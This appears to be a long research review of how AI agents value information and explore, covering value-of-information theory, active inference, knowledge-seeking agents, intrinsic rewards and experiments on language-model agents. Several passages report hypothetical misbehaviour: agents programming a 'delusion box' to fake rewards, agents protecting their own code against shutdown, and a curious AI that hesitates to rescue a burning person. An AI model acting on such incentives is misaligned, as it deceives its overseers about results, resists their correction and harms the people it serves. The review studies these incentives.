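So far the agent has known how much it wants each outcome it can describe. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) consider agents that are unsure how much they want each outcome, so an inquiry can change what counts as a payoff. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and each thinks that one's gain must be the other's loss. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange and each get what they want most.

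London and Mohseni treat this as splitting one option into finer ones. Suppose an agent values its best option at 6, but expects that with more thought it would distinguish two equally likely ways of carrying it out, one worth 8 and the other worth 4. It could then choose the better way, so the thinking is worth 2. They prove that such thinking has positive expected value if the agent's present valuation equals the average of the valuations it expects to have later, and if it considers it possible that the finer options will differ in value.

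When thinking uses time or other resources, the agent should continue only while the expected gain from another round is at least equal to the value of the resources it would use. If successive rounds would gain 2, 1 and 0.5 and each used resources worth 0.8, the agent should stop after two rounds, with a net gain of 1.4. This assumes each round is worth less than the one before.

The theorem gives an agent a reason to examine its own goals even if it has no interest in self-knowledge for its own sake. But London and Mohseni describe agents that make their existing commitments more precise, not agents that acquire new ones. A paperclip maximizer might have reason to work out whether a clip too small to hold paper counts as a paperclip, but working that out wouldn't make it care about beetles.

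London and Mohseni also suggest that an agent could include a catch-all option, "something I haven't considered", and discover new actions by splitting it. To calculate whether splitting it is worthwhile, the agent must estimate how good those actions will be, which is much the same guess as v*.

### Where v* could come from

Sometimes the agent knows what a discovery would be worth but can't imagine how to make it. Halpern, Rong and Saxena mention the unsolved problem of proving that P ≠ NP. A mathematician may know that a proof would be very valuable but have no idea what it would look like. Such an agent can use the known value and only has to guess how likely its search is to succeed.

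The chance of a surprise is often easier to estimate than its value. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem about species, which is how likely the next animal is to be of a new kind after many have been caught. In a model that the geneticist Warren Ewens published in 1972, the chance is θ/(θ + n), where *n* is the number caught so far and θ measures how varied the collector expects the population to be. If θ is 5, the chance after 95 animals is 5%. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how an expected-utility maximiser can hold such beliefs without being able to describe any of the undiscovered objects.

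The chance of finding something no one has thought of doesn't necessarily fall as discoveries accumulate. Karni and Vierø point out that every newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, while the discovery of the structure of DNA showed that there was more to learn than people had thought.

The agent still can't tell from this how much the next surprise will be worth. It could average the value of its past surprises, but a few very large ones may dominate the average. Suppose 39 of the maximizer's 40 surprises so far were worth nothing and one was worth 8,000. The average is 200, the point at which experimenting with the powder becomes worthwhile. Before the valuable surprise, the average was 0, and a maximizer that relied on it would have kept running the press. An agent that relies on its average will tend to start exploring after it has already been lucky. Other agents' records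 could help here too.

Alternatively, a designer could make the agent optimistic. Halpern, Rong and Saxena adapt an earlier algorithm called RMAX, which assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough will bring the highest possible reward from then on, and then plans as usual. Either it does nearly as well as possible, or it soon learns something new about its world. RMAX has no separate motive to explore, but it overestimates most untried actions. Its assumption is closer to a very high v* that a designer chose for the behaviour it produces than to an honest forecast.

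### Is a high v* just curiosity?

An agent with a high v* would look curious. It would give up a reliable gain to experiment with a powder, without being able to say what it hoped to find. That choice couldn't show whether the agent expected surprises to be useful or simply liked them. Karni and Vierø's *u* covers both, since excitement about the unknown and confidence that it will be useful can produce the same number.

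The two motives would produce different behaviour if the circumstances changed. After a thousand useless surprises in a row, an agent that valued surprises only for their use would reduce v* and go back to the press, while one that liked surprises for their own sake might carry on. Similarly, a maximizer that knew it was about to make its last decision would place no value on a discovery that could only improve later ones, but someone who liked surprises might still want to see what the powder did.

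So a high v* isn't curiosity in the narrow sense if the agent estimates it from results and revises it. The published formula is incomplete here because it has a rule for revising the chance of a surprise but none for revising v*. If a designer set v* at 300 and the machine never changed it, the machine would in effect have a curiosity drive. A machine that could revise v* would behave exactly the same way until its first surprise.

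## What happens when the objective itself pays for knowledge?

Several researchers have tried to write down one objective from which both goal-seeking and curiosity follow, instead of having a designer fix v* by hand. The best-known attempt is active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience about how brains choose actions, associated mainly with Karl Friston.

### Active inference

An active inference agent chooses an action in five steps.

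1. It represents its preferences as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which a more desirable outcome has a higher probability.
2. It gives each outcome a "surprisal", which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Unwelcome outcomes have a high surprisal, even if the agent fully expects them.
3. For each action, it predicts the possible outcomes and averages their surprisal.
4. It works out how much it expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about something hidden. This is the expected information gain.
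5. It subtracts the information gain from the average surprisal and takes the action with the lowest total.

The total is called expected free energy:

G(a) = −Σ P(o | a) × log p\*(o) − I(a)

P(o | a) is still the agent's forecast, p\*(o) is the preferred probability of outcome *o*, and I(a) is the expected information gain from action *a*.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for choosing experiments. The agent picks the query with the highest β × I − R, where R is the expected regret, or how far the outcome is likely to fall short of what the agent wants. The weight β sets how much expected regret the agent will accept for each unit of information (I).

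Suppose opening a drum would reduce the paperclip machine's production by 3 units, and the drum holds one of two equally likely substances. Opening it would therefore give the machine one bit of information. If each bit adds β = 2 units to the objective, the machine leaves the drum shut, and if β = 4, it opens it. The decision is the same whether or not the machine could use either substance. If it could use neither, the ordinary value of information would be zero, but the bit would still count toward the objective.

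Li and colleagues describe curiosity as a search for knowledge that can improve action, and warn that a very large β leads to aimless information gathering. To avoid this, they count only information about a chosen hidden quantity that matters to the task. That helps, but someone still has to decide in advance what is worth knowing, which is the hard part of the original objection.

The weight on information, β, is derived as the "temperature" of the preference distribution, which measures how flat that distribution is. An agent with a high β is nearly indifferent between outcomes, so it has little to lose by investigating. As its preferences concentrate on the best outcomes, β approaches zero and the objective stops rewarding information. An agent that cared intensely about paperclips would therefore have very little curiosity of this kind.

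Li and colleagues also let β change over time. It rises when useful information is scarce relative to the regret of getting it, and falls as the agent becomes less uncertain. They tested this in simulations where an agent takes sensor readings to find the source of a chemical plume, then sends a response team. They compared this curious agent with one that took readings at random, one that only sought information, and one that chose whichever reading it expected to improve the response most. When mistakes in some areas were penalized more heavily, the last of these finished with the lowest expected loss according to its own beliefs, but the curious agent did best when judged against the true source.

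The rule that rewards information beat the one-step calculation. So a reward for information can make up for short-sighted planning, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would help an agent that planned several readings ahead.

The same limit applies to the theorems in a second paper, *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026), where Li, Parashar and colleagues ask how large β must be. Their condition is that at least one available query must have enough information, multiplied by β, to cover its expected regret. If the queries can also tell the truth apart from the alternatives, the probability the agent gives to wrong hypotheses is expected to fall to ε at some point within

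T = β × H / (A × ε)

steps, where H is the agent's initial uncertainty and A measures how well its queries separate the truth from the alternatives. With β = 1, H = 2, A = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 40 steps. With β = 2 it is 80, because an agent that is paid more for information is freer to spend time on queries that settle little. In simulations, agents with too small a β failed to learn the truth, and once β was large enough, raising it further only added regret. Li and colleagues advise making it just large enough to matter. They add that the guarantees may be conservative and can weaken if the agent's model of the world is wrong.

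### Where the information term comes from

Active inference derives curiosity from its objective, so it matters whether that objective is just outcome-maximising under another name. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, argue that it isn't. They start with an agent that has a desired distribution over outcomes and point out that the agent could use this distribution in two different ways.

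An agent with a desired distribution over outcomes could maximise the average log-probability of its outcomes under that distribution. This is ordinary reward-maximising if the reward for an outcome is the logarithm of its desired probability. Or the agent could minimise the divergence between the distribution of outcomes it expects and the desired one.

If the desired distribution is 90% silver paperclips and 10% gold, a reward-maximiser makes only silver ones, because silver has the higher reward every time, while a matching agent makes one gold clip in ten. Millidge and colleagues suggest that this could explain what psychologists call probability matching. When one option is right 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the less likely option about a tenth of the time. They are then right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but would be right 90% of the time if they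 always chose the more likely option.

The divergence equals the negative average log-probability minus the entropy of the expected outcomes, which measures how spread out they are. An agent that minimises the divergence therefore has to keep its possible futures broad as well as desirable. The entropy is the sum of the information that outcomes carry about hidden facts and the randomness that would remain if those facts were known. The matching objective therefore contains an information-gain term that the reward objective lacks.

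But the second part of the entropy also matters. Suppose an agent wants to see red half the time and blue half the time. It can open a box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball, toss a coin with one red side and one blue side, or look at a card that is always red. The three options score as follows, in bits.

| Action | Average log-probability (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) | Expected free energy (lower is better) |
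|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Look at the card | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward-maximiser is indifferent between all three options. The matching agent avoids the card but is indifferent between opening the box and tossing the coin, although only the box teaches it anything. Its objective includes an information term, but the coin's randomness counts for as much as the box's information. Only the agent that minimises expected free energy prefers the box.

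Expected free energy is therefore a third objective, and its justification is less secure than its popularity suggests. Li and colleagues introduce it as an upper limit on the agent's expected surprisal. But they then assume that the agent treats its own beliefs as accurate, in which case subtracting the information gain can only make the total smaller than the surprisal, so it is no longer an upper limit. Millidge and colleagues found that it sets a limit on the reward objective or the matching objective only under particular conditions. The information term is part of the objective by definition, and someone who wants only good outcomes has been given no reason to adopt it.

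A matching agent also isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because it has preferences about the whole spread of outcomes and will deliberately produce some that it likes less. Millidge and colleagues note that the two objectives become identical when the desired distribution is sharply peaked. A sharply peaked distribution is the natural way to describe the goal of a machine that maximises paperclips.

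The paper goes too far in the other direction when it claims that maximising reward effectively requires minimising information gain. In the table, the reward-maximiser has no reason to avoid opening the box. The paper's equations also have the agent choose a sequence of actions and forecast the results. If that sequence is fixed in advance, nothing the agent sees can change what it does later, so the value of information is zero by the ordinary formula as well. Information can have value again if the reward-maximiser plans a different response to each possible observation. The maximiser that would pay up to 4 for an ore survey does this, and its formula has no separate term for information either.

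### Agents that want only to learn

A designer can also drop the external goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent that considers every computable world, as AIXI does, but receives no rewards. Its only goal is to explore its world as thoroughly as possible. Orseau proved that, for some ways of weighting the future, it eventually does this optimally, unlike AIXI.

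Such an agent is like the beetle-counter, except that its objective covers the whole world instead of beetles. It assigns a starting probability to each program that might be generating its observations. Its utility is minus the total starting probability of the programs that still fit what it has seen. If it begins with eight equally likely programs, its utility is −1. An observation that rules out four raises its utility to −½, and one that rules out two more raises it to −¼.

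In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compared how four agents would behave if they could tamper with their own inputs. They imagined giving each agent a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and the world and alters observations however the agent programs it to.

- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward forever. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5, it does so at the latest when it thinks the probability that such a box exists is above two-thirds.
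- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, has the box show it that the goal has been reached.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next observation correctly, has the box show it something simple and repetitive.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box. It already knows what it told the box to display, so the display rules out hardly any programs, and it blocks the view of a world that could rule out many more.

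Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to keep its code intact, because nothing else threatens its supply of fake rewards. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, since it can't learn if it is shut down, but staying intact isn't enough to satisfy it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence.

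These arguments are mostly informal, as Ring and Orseau say. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows which world it is in, and they only expect the learning version to act similarly. The comparison is also harsher on goal-seekers than it needs to be, because their goal-seeker wants certain observations. A maximizer that wanted actual paperclips, and predicted that the box would produce only pictures of them, would have no reason to switch it on, though how to build such a machine is a separate question. And the knowledge-seeker behaves "as designed" only because it was designed only to seek knowledge, so it would take apart a working paperclip factory if that taught it more than leaving the factory alone.

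This objective also rewards randomness. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the agent's history, so ten tosses reduce it by a factor of about a thousand, though the agent learns nothing about the coin. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that agents which seek improbable observations act like knowledge-seekers only when the world is deterministic. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixes this by defining utility as the change in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Tossing the coin then has no utility once the agent knows it is fair. The paper proves that this agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes this agent's goal in the same notation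 as active inference, as expected information gain with no preferred outcomes.

### Four ways to pay for curiosity

Practical learning systems can't consider every program, so their designers give them an intrinsic reward for novelty or for learning itself, which takes less computation. This is usually added to the reward for the system's task. There are four main kinds of intrinsic reward.

- A novelty count pays more for things the system has seen less often. A common formula is 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has seen the thing, which pays 1 for the first sighting, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth.
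- Prediction error pays for being surprised.
- Information gain pays for changes in the system's beliefs about how the world works.
- Learning progress pays for improvement, for example the drop in prediction error after the system has updated its model.

Suppose a machine can either watch a broken screen that shows one of 1,024 patterns at random every second, or read a map that shows which of 1,024 plots contains ore. Each pattern carries 10 bits of surprise, and so does the map the first time the machine reads it. A machine rewarded for prediction error gets 10 bits once from the map and 600 bits a minute from the screen, so it will watch the screen forever. This is often called the noisy TV problem.

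A novelty count has a milder form of the same problem. The reward for the map falls to 0.1 after a hundred looks, but the reward for the screen falls that far only after each pattern has appeared about a hundred times, which takes more than a day. A reward for information gain gives 10 bits for the map and nothing for the screen, provided that the machine knows the patterns are random. A machine rewarded for learning progress also stops watching the screen, because its predictions don't improve, but it can abandon subjects it could learn for the same reason. With the three covered coins, seeing two of them doesn't improve a prediction of whether the number of heads is odd, so the machine would get no reward for the first two looks.

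### The alarm

These examples suggest that information gain is the right thing to reward. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) tested that idea and several others, using a definition of exploration that doesn't depend on any reward.

Their criterion extends Blackwell's ordering of experiments from single tests to whole ways of behaving. One policy explores at least as well as another if someone with only the first policy's records could use them to simulate the records the second would have produced. They may add random noise and collect data for longer, but the simulation must be as accurate as required in every world that might be the real one. A policy is strictly worse than another if its records can be simulated from the other's, but not the reverse.

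They apply this to a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. If it chooses the display, pressing buttons produces digits and colours according to a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

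Inspecting is strictly better by the criterion. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can make up realistic display readings itself. If it had played instead, it couldn't reconstruct the answer it passed up, because the alarm might still ring no matter how long it has been silent.

Viteri and colleagues then worked out what a perfect maximiser of each reward would do, so none of the failures comes from poor training.

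| Reward | Choice at startup |
|---|---|
| Novelty count, totalled over any fixed period of 64 steps or more | Play |
| Prediction error, with later rewards discounted | Play |
| Empowerment, with later rewards discounted | Play |
| Information gain, with later rewards discounted | Inspect |
| Information gain, totalled forever without discounting | No preference |

Novelty counts and prediction error fail because the display keeps producing varied and unpredictable readings. Empowerment rewards an agent for how much its actions can influence what it will observe. It fails because the buttons control the digits on the display, and an agent that inspects gives up that control.

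An agent that maximises information gain is indifferent between inspecting and only listening if it doesn't mind how long it waits, but not otherwise. In the example, the agent starts out thinking that the alarm is as likely to ring as not, and that each further tick of delay is half as likely as the one before. Inspecting immediately supplies one of the two bits there are to learn, but an agent that only listens eventually gets both. After ten silent ticks, it is already 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. Listening alone is a failure only because the criterion requires accuracy in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late. An agent that weights worlds by their probability, as an expected-utility maximiser does, would lose very little by only listening.

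Other ways of measuring a change of belief can go wrong more seriously. In a separate example, one policy reveals four hidden bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Information gain correctly scores these policies at 4 and 3. But if the reward is the total amount by which the agent's probabilities move, going from sixteen equally likely possibilities to certainty in one step scores 1.875, while revealing three bits one at a time scores 1 for each bit, for a total of 3. An agent with this reward therefore prefers the policy that reveals less. Viteri and colleagues also found a case in which a policy can be optimal for a form of learning progress, based on how well the agent can compress its records, and still explore less well than another policy.

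Viteri and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each of them some probability, the undiscounted total information gain goes up with every strict improvement in exploration. They also construct a score that goes up in the same way for any set of worlds, but there is no general way to compute it. A simplified version beat one of the belief-based rewards in 18 of 22 small sets of worlds, though it had won none of the comparisons in an earlier test. They don't claim that it is better in general.

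Sometimes no policy can learn everything. In another of their examples, the agent can look up only one of two hidden facts. Neither choice can simulate the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them. Suppose one fact is whether there is ore under the paperclip maximizer's plot (probability 0.1) and the other is whether a certain beetle is male or female (even odds). The answer about the beetle carries one bit of information and the answer about the ore only 0.47, because the agent is already fairly sure there isn't any. An agent rewarded for information gain will look up the beetle's sex, even though that is worth nothing to the maximizer and the ore survey is worth 4.

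A designer could give more reward for the bits that would improve later decisions. The correct reward for each bit would be its value of information, and an agent that can calculate that value doesn't need the reward.

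## Do systems trained only for reward learn to explore?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by making the actions that led to reward more likely. A system rewarded only for results has no separate incentive to find things out, but it might still learn to explore if exploring tends to lead to more reward later.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that curiosity is a learned ability that emerges only in some environments. He also posted the piece as a comment under Soares's post about an agent that looks curious to a naive observer.

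- The environment is too unpredictable for a fixed response to work, but not so unpredictable that discoveries are worthless.
- The learner can use what it finds out to get more reward. Gwern says that plants are never curious and herbivores not very.
- It lives long enough to recover the cost of learning, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old.
- It can remember what it found.

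Gwern offers no experiments of his own, but two other researchers have tested similar conditions.

### A purely greedy objective

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked whether an agent trained only to maximise reward would learn to explore. They expected that it would if it had a memory, if its environment recurred so that early discoveries stayed useful, and if training credited early actions with much later rewards.

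The first task was a bandit problem with three levers, each of which gave a reward with a probability that was fixed within each episode. After every episode, the probabilities had a 1-in-*n* chance of changing, so each set lasted *n* episodes on average. The second task was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent had to find a goal and avoid holes. Reaching the goal in *t* steps gave a reward of 1/*t*, so a five-step route earned 0.2 and a ten-step route 0.1. Each grid also lasted *n* episodes on average.

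The agent was a version of Llama 3.2, a language model with about 3 billion parameters. Rentschler and Roberts trained it to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. They then reduced the recurrence, the memory and the horizon in turn. On their scale, 0 is the average reward from acting at random and 1 is the reward of an agent that already knows what to do.

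| Setup | Three levers | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Full setup (30 episodes on average, memory of 1,024 tokens) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 episodes on average | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 episodes on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| A new environment every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.05 | – |
| No credit for later episodes | About the same as the full setup | 0.41 |

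With the full setup, the lever agent beat two standard methods that have exploration built in. Thompson sampling scored 0.61. Epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the option that looks best but sometimes picks at random, scored 0.50. Rentschler and Roberts point out that these methods are designed to do well in the long run, so another method can beat them over short periods.

The low scores show that exploration no longer increased reward, but the agents may still have been exploring. If the levers change after every episode, no agent can do better than chance however much it explores, and Thompson sampling also scored about zero. An agent with no memory might try everything and forget the results.

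Rentschler and Roberts also recorded where the agent went in Frozen Lake. Over ten trials on one grid, it spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% after the seventh, while the share of steps it spent at the goal rose from zero to 2%. But in some trials it never found the goal, and in others it found it early by chance and then stopped exploring.

Surprisingly, the lever agent still explored after the long horizon was removed. Training now taught it only to predict the immediate reward from each pull, yet it did about as well as before. It can't have learned that exploring leads to higher rewards later, because later rewards didn't count.

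Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model was doing something close to Thompson sampling by accident. A network trained this way would normally predict each lever's average payment. In the earlier two-lever example, it would never try the new lever, because that lever averages 0.5 and the known one averages 0.6. But a language model's prediction can also vary with irrelevant details of the record it reads. If it predicted about 0.9 for the new lever half the time and about 0.1 the other half, the agent would often try it. In support of this, they found that agents given the same levers but different random histories varied a lot in their first choices and became more consistent as evidence built up. They acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism theoretically.

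A simpler mechanism might explain some of this. By Laplace's rule, an untried lever has a ½ chance of giving a reward, and a lever that has failed once has a ⅓ chance. An agent that cared only about the next reward would therefore switch to an untried lever after a first failure, without randomness or foresight. In Frozen Lake, where reaching the goal takes a series of moves, the short horizon cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41, so foresight seems to matter more when useful information is further away.

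### Do language-model agents explore?

Language-model agents are language models that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Developers first train the models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then often reward them for completing tasks. These agents are therefore not trained only for reward, but there is more evidence about them than about any other advanced system.

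*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gave agents 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two peers, and repeated this 30 times. A standard rule that favours less-tried options mostly settled on the better peer. The language-model agents stuck with one peer from the first few rounds, frequently the worse one. Even an agent that calculates perfectly sometimes abandons a good option, but the simple rule's better results suggest that the language-model agents stopped exploring too soon.

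Agents can also stop searching too early. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find an item someone had referred to in conversation. The stronger models chose the right item 87–91% of the time once they had come across it, but in 70–92% of their failures, they never came across it. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise concludes that too little exploration limits agents' understanding of an environment more than poor recall does. It suggests that agents explore too little because training encourages them to finish tasks in as few steps as possible.

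In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how training on task reward affects exploration. They told agents to explore three simulated text environments for up to 100 steps, with no task to complete, and measured how much of a predefined checklist of places, objects and possible actions each agent found. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5% before training on task reward and 18.8% after. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%.

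Training only for reward therefore made these models explore less. This fits Gwern's view that agents won't learn to explore where they can succeed without it. Ye and colleagues describe such training as mostly rewarding agents for set tasks in familiar settings, where surveying the environment broadly would seldom increase their reward.

But language models can explore well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, found 89.5% of the checklist. When Ye and colleagues gave its notes to Qwen3-4B, Qwen's success rate on tasks rose by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the weaker explorers made it slightly worse. The test measured how well agents could explore when instructed to, so it doesn't show whether they would choose to.

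Ye and colleagues also tried adding a reward for covering the checklist, with about one exploration run for every five task runs. Qwen3-4B's average success rate was 73.9% with task reward alone and 77.2% with both rewards. It reached 79.5% when the model trained on both could also explore before receiving its task. So an intrinsic reward can improve task performance, at least when the people training the model know what to put on the checklist.

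An agent also has to pay attention to what it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to each task where agents were likely to find it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw help text for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs but used the command in 0.5%.

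Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents ignored the solution because they suspected a trap or thought using it was cheating. They had a language model read the agents' reasoning, and found that agents which ignored the solution generally hadn't mentioned it at all. Written reasoning may leave out things that affected a decision. But gpt-oss-120b also used more of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench when it reasoned for longer (46% at high effort, 18% at low effort), which would be odd if it was avoiding them on purpose.

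Narrow training made this worse. A model fine-tuned on successful AppWorld runs solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model fine-tuned on a wider range of tasks. But with ten attempts, it solved 65.8%, compared with 69.0% for the broadly trained model. It was also less likely to use the planted solutions. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of fine-tuning models to pay more attention to these solutions, but none worked.

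Exploring also uses up actions, which a checklist of discoveries doesn't count. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores systems by how few actions they need to solve unfamiliar environments, compared with people, so an agent that explores aimlessly does badly. The test also requires planning, memory and working out what the goal is, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so it doesn't measure exploration alone. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on the checklist than the weaker models, so their failures may not be a permanent limit on language models.

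### Credit across attempts

Designers can encourage exploration without rewarding knowledge, by changing which results count towards an action's reward. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, did this with a method called LaMer. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting position, and after a failure it writes a note to guide its next attempt. Training credits each action with success on later attempts as well as the current one. By default, success on the next attempt earns 0.6 times as much credit as success on the current one, and success on the attempt after that earns 0.36 times as much.

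Suppose an agent can either guess, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, or spend the first attempt looking around and be sure of succeeding on the second. If each attempt earns credit only for its own result, guessing on the first attempt is worth 0.3 and looking around is worth nothing. Under LaMer, guessing is worth 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.49 × 0.3, or about 0.48, and looking around is worth 0.6.

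Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two puzzle games, Sokoban and MineSweeper, and on a simulated shopping site called Webshop. They compared LaMer with the best of four ordinary training methods, giving both the same number of attempts per training update. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | Ordinary, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
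|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as one would expect if it was giving up early success to learn. Unlike those two, Sokoban has no hidden facts to discover, because the player can see the whole board. The agent's written notes seem to matter most in Sokoban. When the agent had only a record of its earlier moves and no notes, its Sokoban score fell to 34.8%, lower than with ordinary training, but it still scored 69.5% on MineSweeper and 89.3% on Webshop.

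Giving later attempts more weight didn't always help. Of the weights that Jiang and colleagues tried, 0.9 worked best for MineSweeper and 0.6 for the other two. The LaMer agent's skill carried over to related tasks. After training on four kinds of household chores in a text simulation, it was tested on two new kinds. It succeeded at 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent, and at 50.2% of tasks that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%.

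Other researchers are extending the approach. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information and reports consistently better results than training on outcomes alone. *MAGE* (2026) adapts it to settings with several agents. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes ORBIT, a method that trains agents on many tasks so that they can cope with entirely new environments.

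### How does a learner get started?

A capable planner can work out that it should explore, but a learner may need to explore before it can become a capable planner. This worry is behind Emlyn's story in 2000, and a commenter under Soares's post thinks it is why powerful AIs will probably have curiosity drives. A curiosity drive adds to the reward signal, so the learner can improve its skills and understanding of the world through free play.

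Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a similar view. He compares human evolution to a huge search over designs for a learning system, including its reward, and he strongly expects that such a search would add a curiosity term to the reward. He points out that the term is fairly simple and that animals much simpler than humans seem to have an innate curiosity drive. Programmers already use such terms, for example in systems that learn Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to do a lot right before scoring any points. He doubts that anyone will build advanced AI through such a blind search, but he expects programmers to write the curiosity term themselves, because they will find that training in a complex environment doesn't work without it.

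Byrnes doesn't think a finished agent would need the curiosity drive. He compares the drive to an innate desire to keep the queen in chess, which a chess program doesn't need because it can learn from experience when losing it is bad. Similarly, he has read extremely boring books because he expected them to help with something he wanted to do, even though his curiosity was pulling him away from them. So he thinks designers could plausibly turn the drive off once an AI was intelligent enough.

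Rentschler and Roberts's agents learned to explore with no curiosity term in their reward. But their training data came from agents that acted entirely at random, so the experiment's design already ensured that every option got tried. The agents that learned to explore also started from a model trained on a great deal of human writing. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to explore from reward once it has varied experience to learn from, but it doesn't show that reward alone would provide that experience.

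LaMer also had a head start, because Qwen3-4B could solve 1.4% of Webshop tasks on its first attempt before any of this training. If its chance were 1.4% on every task, 24 attempts would have a 29% chance of producing at least one success to learn from. If its chance were one in a million, that figure would be about 0.002%, and training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Byrnes's argument is strongest in cases like that, where a reward for novelty could keep the learner trying new things until it succeeded.

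The varied experience doesn't have to come from a curious individual, though. Gwern argues that a kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull, but a new robot cat can start with everything earlier robots learned and needs only to adjust to its own body. Robots can also pool what they learn later. If 10,000 of them each make 1,000 choices a day and choose at random 1% of the time, each makes only ten random choices a day, but together they make 100,000.

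Random choices rarely find anything that requires a long series of correct steps. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row from four options each, a random attempt has about a one in a trillion chance, and a fleet of machines making a million attempts a day would take about 3,000 years on average. For hard problems, Gwern suggests giving each machine one theory of the world and having it act on that theory until it succeeds or destroys itself. If the fleet's shared model gave a theory a 5% chance of being true, about one machine in 20 would act as though that theory were certain. The fleet as a whole would explore efficiently, even though each machine acted on only one theory. This works only if the machines are expendable and one machine's failure doesn't destroy the others.

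Gwern adds that AIs can learn from records of people, who may have explored so much that the AIs need to explore little themselves. This would get a new AI past the first stage without its own curiosity drive, but it would rely on the curiosity of the people who produced the records.

A search over designs might therefore be more likely to favour a curiosity term when each learner starts with little knowledge and has to learn alone than when learners inherit or share what they know. Even if Byrnes is right about the first kind of search, it doesn't follow that every capable system needs the term.

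### A calculation, a habit or a drive

A system's motives can differ from the reward used to train it. Suppose a designer rewards the paperclip machine only for making paperclips, in warehouses where opening sealed drums often helps production later. Training will make the machine more likely to open drums, but at least three mechanisms could explain this. The machine might predict that opening a drum will lead to more paperclips. It might open drums out of habit, without predicting anything. Or it might have acquired a drive to find out what is in them.

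All three machines could earn the same reward during training, so the designer would need to test a machine in new situations to tell which kind it was. On its last decision before shutdown, the calculating machine would leave a drum shut, while the other two might open it. If the drum had a glass lid and visibly held only water, the machine with the habit might still open it, but the one with the drive would have nothing to find out. Byrnes gives a more alarming example of a drive, an AI that hesitates to rescue someone from a fire because it is curious about how people behave when they are burning.

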